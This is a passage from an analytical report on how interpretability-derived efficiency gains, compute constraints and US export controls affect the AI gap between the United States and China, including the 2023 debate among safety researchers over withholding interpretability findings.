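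Head-specific caches and latent attention remove the same waste, so their savings don't multiply. Separately, they shrink the cache by factors of about 2 and 3.6. Multiplied, those would give a factor of about 7 and leave 4.5 GiB. But all heads in a layer share latent attention's stored vectors, so the software can drop an old vector only if no head in that layer needs it. If 15% of heads look far back and are scattered at random, the chance that a layer with 64 heads has none is 0.85⁶⁴, or about 1 in 33,000. Nearly every layer must therefore keep all its vectors, and the cache stays at 9 GiB. A developer who already uses latent attention gains almost nothing from knowing which heads retrieve, unless it changes the design so that whole layers don't need old text.

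Some factors also have a limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that numbers cannot have fewer than 1 bit and that no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

### How much interpretability contributed

The data limit what one could claim about interpretability's contribution to training gains, though they don't give a figure for its share. Under the narrow definition, none of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues identify up to 2023 comes from an explanation of a model's internals. The transformer had to exist before anyone could study its attention heads, and researchers corrected the balance between model size and data by training many models and comparing their losses. Interpretability could still have contributed to the unexplained factor of 6.5 or to progress after 2023.

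Under the broad definition, interpretability's share of the progress depends almost entirely on which innovations one credits to it. Counting every change in the table's third row, including mixture of experts, would give 12%. Potts's claim that all major innovations come from analysing networks would also cover the transformer, which would bring the share close to 100%.

The total also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that mixture-of-experts transformers seem to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, because compute keeps growing. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so they show no yearly progress.

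For savings in use, the narrow definition credits interpretability with StreamingLLM and head-specific caches, and arguably with part of the gain from learned sinks. Only learned sinks are used in leading open models, and most of the saving in those models comes from the attention window. To estimate the gains properly, researchers would need to remove such methods one at a time from a current large model and retrain it each time, as Gundlach and colleagues did with tiny models. They would also need to measure memory and speed, not just training compute.

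## What efficiency does to the gap between states

Both states can use a published method for saving compute, so it narrows the gap between them only if the compute-constrained state gains more from it. If the concern is a fixed dangerous capability, however, the constrained state needs only enough effective compute to reach that capability, even if it remains behind its rival.

### Access and performance

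Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as a conversion of money into performance in two steps:

performance = f(g(investment))

The function g gives the number of operations an investment buys, which depends on chips and their prices. The function f gives the performance a developer gets from those operations, which depends on algorithms. An improvement in either makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also means that a given investment produces a better model, so the developers with the most compute move further ahead (the performance effect).

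Access to an AI capability can spread quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with large, moderate and small budgets, and a capability that requires a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, the developer with the large budget reaches the capability first, followed by the one with the moderate budget and eventually the one with the small budget. By then, the first developer has much stronger models.

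The simplest version of the framework assumes that all developers have constant budgets, benefit from every improvement, and use only models they trained themselves. In practice, the largest investors have raised their budgets fastest, which widens their lead. They also keep more of their methods secret. A longer 2023 version of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* contrasts GPT-2, whose design and data OpenAI described in 2019, with GPT-4, for which it published almost no such details in 2023. But smaller developers can pay to use a leader's model, download open weights or steal closed ones. The paper's curves are illustrations that aren't based on data, so they show the direction of each effect but not its size.

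### Reinvested savings

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei uses the performance effect to defend export controls. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek. He was responding to the view that DeepSeek's cheap V3 and R1 models had undermined the case for the controls.

According to Amodei, leading AI companies regularly find efficiency gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. In his example, a model that solves 40% of a set of programming tasks costs $10 million to train, and one that solves 60% costs $100 million. A twofold gain would halve both costs. He says companies put the entire saving into stronger models instead of spending less, because stronger models are so valuable.

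He also argued that V3 was no more efficient than the trend would predict. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling fourfold each year, and put V3 about a factor of 2 behind the leading American models of the previous year. A model of V3's quality should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3's reported $5.6 million was "on-trend at best". He added that American companies would soon apply any new methods from DeepSeek to training runs costing billions.

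Spending since then fits his prediction. In November 2025, Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China's AI capabilities* put planned American investment for 2026 at around $490 billion. By April 2026, Chan was citing plans for $650 billion from just four companies. Cheaper training had evidently not led American companies to buy fewer chips. The argument would hold even if spending stayed flat, since a more efficient method gives a developer a better model for the same budget.

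### The arithmetic of the gap

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose the rival's developers have 10 units and the constrained state's developers have 1. A twofold gain then has the following results, depending on who can use it:

| Who benefits | Rival | Constrained state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Both | 20 | 2 | 10 to 1 |
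| Only the constrained state | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| Only the rival | 20 | 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Both, but the gain is threefold at the rival's scale | 30 | 2 | 15 to 1 |

The last row shows a gain that grows with scale, as the largest past gains did. Publishing such a method widens the gap even though both sides use it.

Publication can narrow the gap if one side already had the method. If an American company has kept a twofold gain to itself, the ratio is 20 to 1, and a leak or a Chinese rediscovery brings it back to 10 to 1. Amodei similarly cautions that DeepSeek's innovations help American laboratories only to the extent that the laboratories had not already found them. Most of the interpretability-derived gains in the previous sections were public from the start. Nvidia built StreamingLLM into its software, and Huawei published RazorAttention, so neither country had either method to itself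 for long.

The earlier formula for turning a gain into months also gives the time that the constrained state needs to reach the rival's present level:

lag in months = 12 × log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Yearly growth | Lag at 10 to 1 | Lag at 5 to 1 | Value of a private twofold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 18 months | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 11 months | 4.6 months |
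| 12 times | 11 months | 8 months | 3.3 months |

The first two rows count only better algorithms, at the two rates from the previous section. The third assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and both sides quadruple their compute. The lag is then less than half as long as in the first row, although the rival still has ten times the compute, so a short lag is not evidence that the two sides have similar resources.

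### When a public saving helps the weaker side more

The table assumes that a gain is worth the same factor on any hardware. Latent attention, which shrinks the cache, helps an H20 more than an H200 only where the operator cannot link chips. On a single chip, it lets an H20 hold three full-length conversations with the reference model instead of none, and an H200 seven instead of two. But an operator would normally link several chips and store the weights only once. Two linked H20s then have 128 gigabytes left for caches and two linked H200s have 218, so the H200s can hold about 1.7 times as many conversations whatever the cache size.

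A method can still favour weaker chips if it replaces a resource they lack with one they have. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (quadrillion operations per second, presumably 4-bit) | 2 | 35 to 50 | 18 to 25 |
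| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 19 to 22 | about 5 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 | 2 |

Nvidia's lead over the Huawei chip is widest in arithmetic and narrowest in memory capacity. A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic and more memory, so it suits the Huawei chip well. Most interpretability-derived gains instead save memory and bandwidth, which lets a chip serve more users at once. If the saving is large enough, however, arithmetic becomes the limit, which favors Nvidia.

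The ratio between the two states' effective compute matters less if the danger is a particular capability, such as helping to design a biological weapon. Suppose this capability takes 10 units of effective compute and the constrained state has 1. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, its developers will get there in about 25 months. An extra twofold efficiency gain shortens this to about 18 months, whether or not the rival has it too.

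Pilz and colleagues stress the interval between the first developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others, because governments can use that time to prepare defences. If neither the leader nor the others have the capability yet, a public efficiency gain brings both dates forward equally and leaves the interval unchanged. If the leader already has it, the gain shortens the interval by 7.6 months.

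A leader can defend itself by using its better models and running more copies of them, but some technologies favour the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, a defender with a very capable protein model may still struggle to find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Some protein models also take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations, which a single H20 running at 40% of its top speed could perform in about three weeks. Chip controls can hardly prevent such training, even without further efficiency gains.

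For larger models, an efficiency gain lets a state develop a dangerous model sooner only if it reduces the compute needed for training. Most gains derived from interpretability reduce only the compute needed to run a model, so they help a state run more copies of a dangerous model once it has one.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that developers with little compute will approach the performance of the leaders, even if the leaders scale up exponentially faster, because each further increase in compute lowers a model's loss by less. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to compute^(−0.15). If the leader's avoidable loss is 0.50, a developer with a tenth of the compute has 0.71, a gap of 0.21. Once both have 1,000 times as much effective compute, the figures are 0.18 and 0.25, and the gap is 0.07. A single twofold efficiency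 gain that is public, and so available to both, reduces the gap by about 10%, although the leader still has ten times as much compute.

How much this helps the weaker side depends on whether a small difference in loss matters in practice. Pilz and colleagues note that a slight advantage can be worth a great deal in contests that only the better performer wins, such as high-speed trading. Military uses may be similar. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument to the compute a model uses to answer. The benefit of extra compute per task eventually runs out when measured by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. The paper separately considers an actor who uses more compute to do more tasks. That benefit need not run out in the same way, since ten times the chips can do ten times as many tasks of equal difficulty.

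### Scarcity and research

The other argument for the weaker side is that a shortage of chips makes its engineers better at using them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) said the controls might be accelerating China's progress. Liu and Lee's legal analysis, *Strategic Stalemates* (2026), concludes that controls often increase China's self-reliance and its research and development.

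The best causal evidence concerns an older rule. In June 2007, the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. American officials had first proposed to cover 77 product categories, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 restricted products before 2007 with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

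The export controls achieved their immediate aim of reducing access to restricted goods. Compared with the control group, affected firms imported 89.5% less of these goods by value from the United States and 55.4% less worldwide. But their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Applications related to the restricted technologies rose by 65.1% and those on other subjects by 41.6%, so the firms did more than look for direct replacements. Private firms accounted for most of the response.

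Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361% more patent applications in the related fields, but most had filed hardly any before, so the increase was only 0.07 applications per firm per year.

Several checks support these results only in part. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, patents still increased, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method used only the smaller set of firms with complete data for every year. Most of its estimates were similar in size, but several lost significance. Officials had chosen which products to drop by their military value, the American share of exports and their availability elsewhere, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start. The researchers traced suppliers through 2014 tax records, which date from after the study period. To test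 whether firms had just copied foreign technology, they repeated the analysis with patents that China's patent office later granted, and these increased too.

The firms filed more patents but may not have made up for what they had lost. Their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the control group. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the research led to lasting productivity gains.

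The finding may not apply well to AI. A manufacturer that loses access to a component can pay engineers to design a substitute, while an AI developer needs chips to run the experiments that reveal better methods. Chinese AI developers also publish much of what they find. If scarcity leads DeepSeek to a twofold efficiency gain and DeepSeek describes the method in a technical report, the ratio returns to 10 to 1 once American companies adopt it.

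Experts also disagree about how scarce chips were for DeepSeek. Chan describes efficiency as a response to necessity, but Amodei wrote that export controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. He cited unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that this was within a factor of 2 or 3 of what major American AI companies had. He expected that gap to grow with the next generation of chips.

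### What Chinese developers report

By mid-2025 users could see the effects of the shortage. A few days after releasing Kimi K2 that July, Moonshot AI admitted in a post that the model was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese services, and cites a report that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Open weights were a partial remedy, because foreign companies with enough chips could run the models instead.

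These shortages affected the running of models, where smaller caches help most. By late 2026, reported shortages also affected training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Moonshot relies heavily on rented chips abroad. If it loses all of that access, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and computing capacity within China could not make up the difference.

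Its competitor Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. It instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this claim, it would be a clear case of efficiency substituting for compute. However, one source attributed part of the GLM-5.5 delay to American companies' better safeguards against distillation rather than to a lack of compute.

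The shortage does not affect all developers equally. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. In the same article, Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks moving to domestic hardware could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to controls.

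### How far behind the models are

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general capability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, general capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best open model and closed models, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All three figures come from Epoch AI. Its comparison between countries uses data up to about December 2025. The four-month figure for open models corresponds to an average difference of 8 points on its index, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best open model on cyber tasks in *Open-weight models* was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months.

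The lag may be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch AI's general figure would give a lag of nearly eight months. Private tests may overstate the gap, however, because testers often run open models through outside providers whose versions may perform worse. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that the gap could grow to nine months if safeguards against distillation hold Chinese developers back further.

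These lags are shorter than a large difference in compute would suggest. Semafor cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that leading Chinese firms would spend more than $70 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against the $490 billion planned in the United States at the time. If compute differed by the same ratio, about 7 to 1, the formula above would give lags of 21, 13 and 9 months for growth rates of 3, 6 and 12 times a year. Even at the fastest rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to an effective advantage of only 2.3 to 4.3 times.

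Private efficiency gains in China could explain the difference, but so could several other things. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among competing laboratories, so the gap between the largest training runs may be smaller than 7 to 1. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad, which doesn't count as spending on their own infrastructure. Distillation lets developers gain part of a leader's progress with less training compute than the leader used, and American companies sometimes hold back finished models, which makes their lead look shorter than it is. Comparing open with closed models also mixes differences between countries with differences in release policy.

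The figures do fit the performance effect in one respect. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States, even though access has spread quickly and Chinese laboratories have published many of the best-known efficiency methods of that period.

### Other ways to obtain compute

Doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. For DeepSeek, which reportedly had 50,000 chips, this would equal about $1 billion of additional hardware. Smugglers can supply roughly the same amount. Mint reported in mid-2025 that $1 billion of banned chips had entered China since April. Amodei argues that trade on this scale can stay hidden but that $10 billion or more would be hard to conceal. He considers controls important because he expects the most powerful systems to need millions of chips.

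Domestic production could add more. Besides Huawei's 750,000 chips, Chan mentions that Cambricon, another Chinese company, plans to deliver 500,000 in 2026. Chinese foundries hope to increase their advanced output fivefold within one or two years. But chip counts overstate the computing power this would add. If Huawei's 750,000 chips all matched the 950DT, their total arithmetic rate would equal that of at most about 43,000 Rubins. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more power.

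Licensed imports depend on two governments, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 for now. The November rule restricts rented foreign capacity, though VOA reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security will review, case by case, existing operators' requests to continue.

Efficiency multiplies whatever compute these routes supply, so it is most valuable to a developer that already has many chips. If each major release takes a fixed amount of compute, Moonshot's forecast that the interval between releases would double from 6 to 12 months implies that it would lose half its supply. Doubling training efficiency would restore the old pace. Hyena's 1.25-fold gain, the largest training gain with a clear origin in interpretability, would shorten the interval only to 9.6 months, and Moonshot's American competitors could use it too.

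## Whether withholding interpretability research would help

American secrecy can keep a finding from Chinese developers only if Americans make the finding first. The main works on attention sinks, redundant heads and layers, and induction heads came from these institutions:

| Work | Year | Institutions | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* | 2019 | Carnegie Mellon, Facebook | US |
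| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | 2022 | Anthropic | US |
| H3 | 2022 | Stanford, Buffalo | US |
| Hyena | 2023 | Stanford, Mila | US, Canada |
| *Quantizable Transformers* | 2023 | Qualcomm's Amsterdam laboratory | Netherlands |
| StreamingLLM | 2023 | MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon, Nvidia | US |
| Mamba | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon, Princeton | US |
| ShortGPT | 2024 | Baichuan, Chinese Academy of Sciences | China |
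| *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* | 2024 | Meta, MIT and others | US |
| Retrieval heads | 2024 | Peking University, MIT, Edinburgh and others | China, US, UK |
| RazorAttention | 2024 | Huawei | China |
| DuoAttention | 2024 | MIT, Nvidia, Tsinghua, Edinburgh and others | US, China, UK |
| Gated attention | 2025 | Alibaba, Tsinghua, Stanford, MIT, Edinburgh | China, US, UK |

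Chinese institutions took part in none of the seven works up to 2023 but in five of the six since then. These works are not a random sample, and researchers found the main benefit of gated attention by trial and error. Still, withholding American interpretability research would have protected more in 2022 than it would now.

Even the early findings would have been hard to contain. Withholding Anthropic's induction-head study might have delayed RazorAttention, but Baichuan could have developed ShortGPT on its own models even if Meta had never released Llama. Xiaomi took its learned sinks from OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose code contains the formula for them. OpenAI would have had to withhold the models as well as the research to prevent that.

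Three of the thirteen works have authors in both China and the United States. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Restrictions on sharing would therefore also deprive American researchers of some of their Chinese colleagues' findings.

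### What American law covers

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under which the Bureau of Industry and Security controls chips, also apply to "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. But they exempt published information. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, for example on a website or at an open conference. The exemption also covers manuscripts that researchers send to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers with the intention of publishing them. It does not cover certain encryption software and files for making firearms. An interpretability paper on a public website is therefore outside the EAR, even if Huawei engineers download it.

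BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* similarly protects results that researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. If a company decides to withhold a result, that result can become subject to the EAR. Publishing it removes it from the EAR's scope.

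The law then applies inside the United States too. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, giving technology or source code to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export". BIS's *Deemed Exports* says this counts as an export to the person's country of nationality, but permanent residents and certain protected individuals are exempt. An American company that explained a secret finding to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California would legally be exporting it to China. Whether the company needed a licence would depend on whether BIS had put that kind of information on its control list, who the engineer was, and what the information was for.

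The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the Commerce Department wide power to place export controls on new technologies. The department has to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law student's analysis, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective by these standards, and that agencies have mostly refrained from imposing them for that reason. Interpretability findings look even harder to control than software. Chinese companies already make such findings themselves, and an engineer can explain some of the useful ones in a sentence, such as StreamingLLM's essential instruction to keep the first four tokens.

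In March 2026 NeurIPS, where Alibaba had presented gated attention the year before, announced that it would refuse papers from any institution under US sanctions. The ban would have covered Huawei, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. CAST, China's largest federation of technology professionals, said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding scholars to attend. The Reuters journalist Eduardo Baptista reported that NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day and apologised. NeurIPS said it had linked to a sanctions tool much broader than the restrictions it had to follow.

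The ban would have kept Chinese papers out of an American forum, though Huawei could have posted the same work online. It would have done nothing to stop American findings from reaching China.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

The US government has come closest to controlling knowledge about AI by restricting the models themselves. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now subject to export controls. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had tried without success to make Anthropic pause the release.

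Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreigner access, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States, according to a company statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It had no quick way to block only foreign users, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

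Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, considers the legal basis new in two respects. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated remote access as an export, although BIS had said in three opinions from 2009 to 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

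The order did not restrict papers about the models. Commerce might extend the same reasoning to unpublished details of how a controlled model works, but published findings would stay exempt unless Commerce also changed the regulations. The order affected interpretability research more directly, because for two weeks Anthropic's foreign researchers would have needed a licence to study Mythos 5 at all.

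### The debate about publication

Export control law does not cover published research, so researchers and their employers decide whether to withhold a finding. AI safety researchers debated withholding findings in 2023, but over a different danger. They worried that findings about model internals would make AI more capable everywhere before anyone knew how to make it safe.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding case by case how widely to share a finding, weighing how much it helps safety against how much it helps capabilities. Researchers would first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. They expected a small number of decisions to account for most of the effect. Publishing five minor results without harm is therefore little evidence that publishing a major one is safe.

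Reviewers would also have to recognise which papers contain a major efficiency gain. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 papers do, and that reviewers spot 8 of them but also hold back a tenth of the harmless ones. They would delay 107 papers, 99 of them harmless, and still let 2 important ones through. Real reviewers might do worse, because a finding's use may not be obvious at first. The induction-head study was about how models learn from text in their context, and its use in compressing Huawei's caches became public only two years later.

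Nate Soares of MIRI favoured more secrecy. If he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large community of interpretability researchers who share findings freely with one another but not with the wider world, and who promise not to use them to build more capable AI. His advice for the time being was milder, because he guessed that the field was not yet close to findings that would greatly improve capabilities and thought that secrecy would hinder its growth. He considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private. But he expected interpretability to produce serious capability gains before it made AI safe, and thought researchers would have to work in private by then.

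Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, thought the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish it. He said that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He accepted that researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build more capable models, and he named induction heads as a case that concerned him. But he thought trying to trace indirect effects mostly paralyses people. He wanted a large field that includes academics, and saw secrecy as an obstacle to it.

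Others in the debate added that interpretability consists partly of software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, report problems and fix small faults. One participant said they would rather have capabilities arrive six months earlier, with everyone able to inspect their models, than have neither the speed-up nor the tools.

None of these proposals aims to preserve an American lead. Nanda's proposal for an open field would leave the gap between the two countries roughly unchanged. Soares's proposal that nobody use the findings to build stronger models would too, but both countries would progress more slowly.

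### Whether better interpretability would bring larger gains

The small gains so far are a weak argument for openness if interpretability is immature. Lucius Bushnaq, another safety researcher in the 2023 debate, said interpretability had not improved capabilities much because it was "really bad". He thought safety would require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, in ordinary code and without training. Since developers had found current designs mostly by educated guessing, he expected such deep understanding to reveal large improvements. He wanted researchers to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements early, because doing so later would take time they might not have.

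Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan likewise thought interpretability would probably become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety. Stephen Casper, another participant, pointed out that methods for making a model more interpretable usually make it perform worse. His point applies to training a model to be easy to understand, whereas Bushnaq's forecast was about understanding models that developers have already trained for performance.

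His premise still holds in 2026. Barez and colleagues write that understanding of models' internal mechanisms has lagged behind capabilities, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. The field has advanced, though, and by mid-2024 researchers could apply sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into more interpretable features, to models with billions of parameters.

If efficiency gains grew along with understanding, these tools should have begun to produce some. None of the efficiency methods in the earlier sections relies on them. StreamingLLM and RazorAttention, for example, rely on attention patterns that researchers could already measure in 2019. This is weak evidence against Bushnaq's forecast, because sparse autoencoders provide far less understanding than he described, and a company that used them to save compute might not disclose it.

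He could also turn out to be right as models grow and trying out variants becomes more expensive. Participants in the 2023 debate suggested that developers might then turn to interpretability for ideas. Developers short of chips would have the strongest reason to do so. A clear sign that he was right would be if researchers used a detailed account of a mechanism to find a training improvement that cheaper trial and error had missed.

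### Sorting the research by what it gives away

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to sort research by the risks of rivals working on it together. They consider whether a joint project could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, improve the rival's capabilities relative to the leader's, leak sensitive information or create opportunities for sabotage. Of the four areas of safety research they assess, they judge shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

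Bucknall and colleagues do not assess interpretability, so the following ratings are not theirs. They cover published research, and many are guesses about work that has not yet produced any savings:

| Kind of work | Could it advance the frontier? | Could it help a compute-constrained rival more? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of architectures, such as why sinks form | somewhat, through better designs | only if the rival lacks what the design saves |
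| Importance of heads and layers | little, since it mainly saves memory in use | slightly, where single chips are short of memory |
| Tracing outputs back to training data | possibly a lot, if it leads to better data | no clear reason |
| Editing knowledge and steering behaviour | little | no clear reason |
| Detection of deception | very little directly | no clear reason |

Tracing outputs to training data deserves more attention in this debate. Better data has saved far more training compute than any finding about attention heads, although developers have improved their data with simple filters. A reliable way to identify which texts teach a model a skill could improve on those filters. This is speculative, but if anyone wanted to screen interpretability papers before publication, papers on tracing outputs to training data and on analyzing architectures would be sensible places to start.

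Detecting deception by looking for internal signs that a model is misleading its users takes extra computing rather than saving it. Such monitoring could still help a rival indirectly because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, progress in safety can make a system more suitable for deployment. But the United States also benefits if Chinese models do not deceive their operators. In the early 1960s, it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides gained from preventing accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

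The model under study can matter more than the kind of research. A joint American and Chinese study of an open model exposes only design details that both sides could already see. A similar study of a closed American model could reveal how many layers and experts it has or how it stores its cache. Those details might be more useful to a Chinese developer than the interpretability finding. An American company can keep them secret and still publish methods that it has demonstrated on open models.

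### Time for interpretability

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that export controls could give interpretability research more time. He describes a race between understanding AI models and making them more powerful. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and he feared that extremely capable AI might arrive around the same time. He asked other companies and academics to put more effort into the field.

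He supports export controls on chips partly because they could give the United States a lead of one or two years. The country could use some of that lead to get interpretability working before it builds the most powerful systems, and still stay ahead of China. On this view, efficiency gains that help China catch up leave less time for interpretability, and so does anything that slows interpretability itself.

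Secrecy can delay interpretability research by about as much as publishing a finding would shorten the American lead. Suppose an American company holds a finding as valuable as Hyena's 1.25-fold training gain, and nobody in China would otherwise discover it. Publishing it would shorten the lead by 2.4 months if effective compute triples each year, or by 1.1 months if it grows twelvefold. If a general policy of secrecy made interpretability research a tenth slower, the field would be 2.4 months behind after two years, which would cancel the benefit of protecting even that finding. Protecting a tenfold gain would preserve much more of the lead, but no finding about model internals has produced one.

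Measured lags of 4 to 7 months also leave much less time than Amodei hoped for. That makes each month of lead more valuable, but it also makes it more harmful to slow the research he wants to use that lead for. Companies may withhold some work for commercial reasons. Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for a model's decisions.
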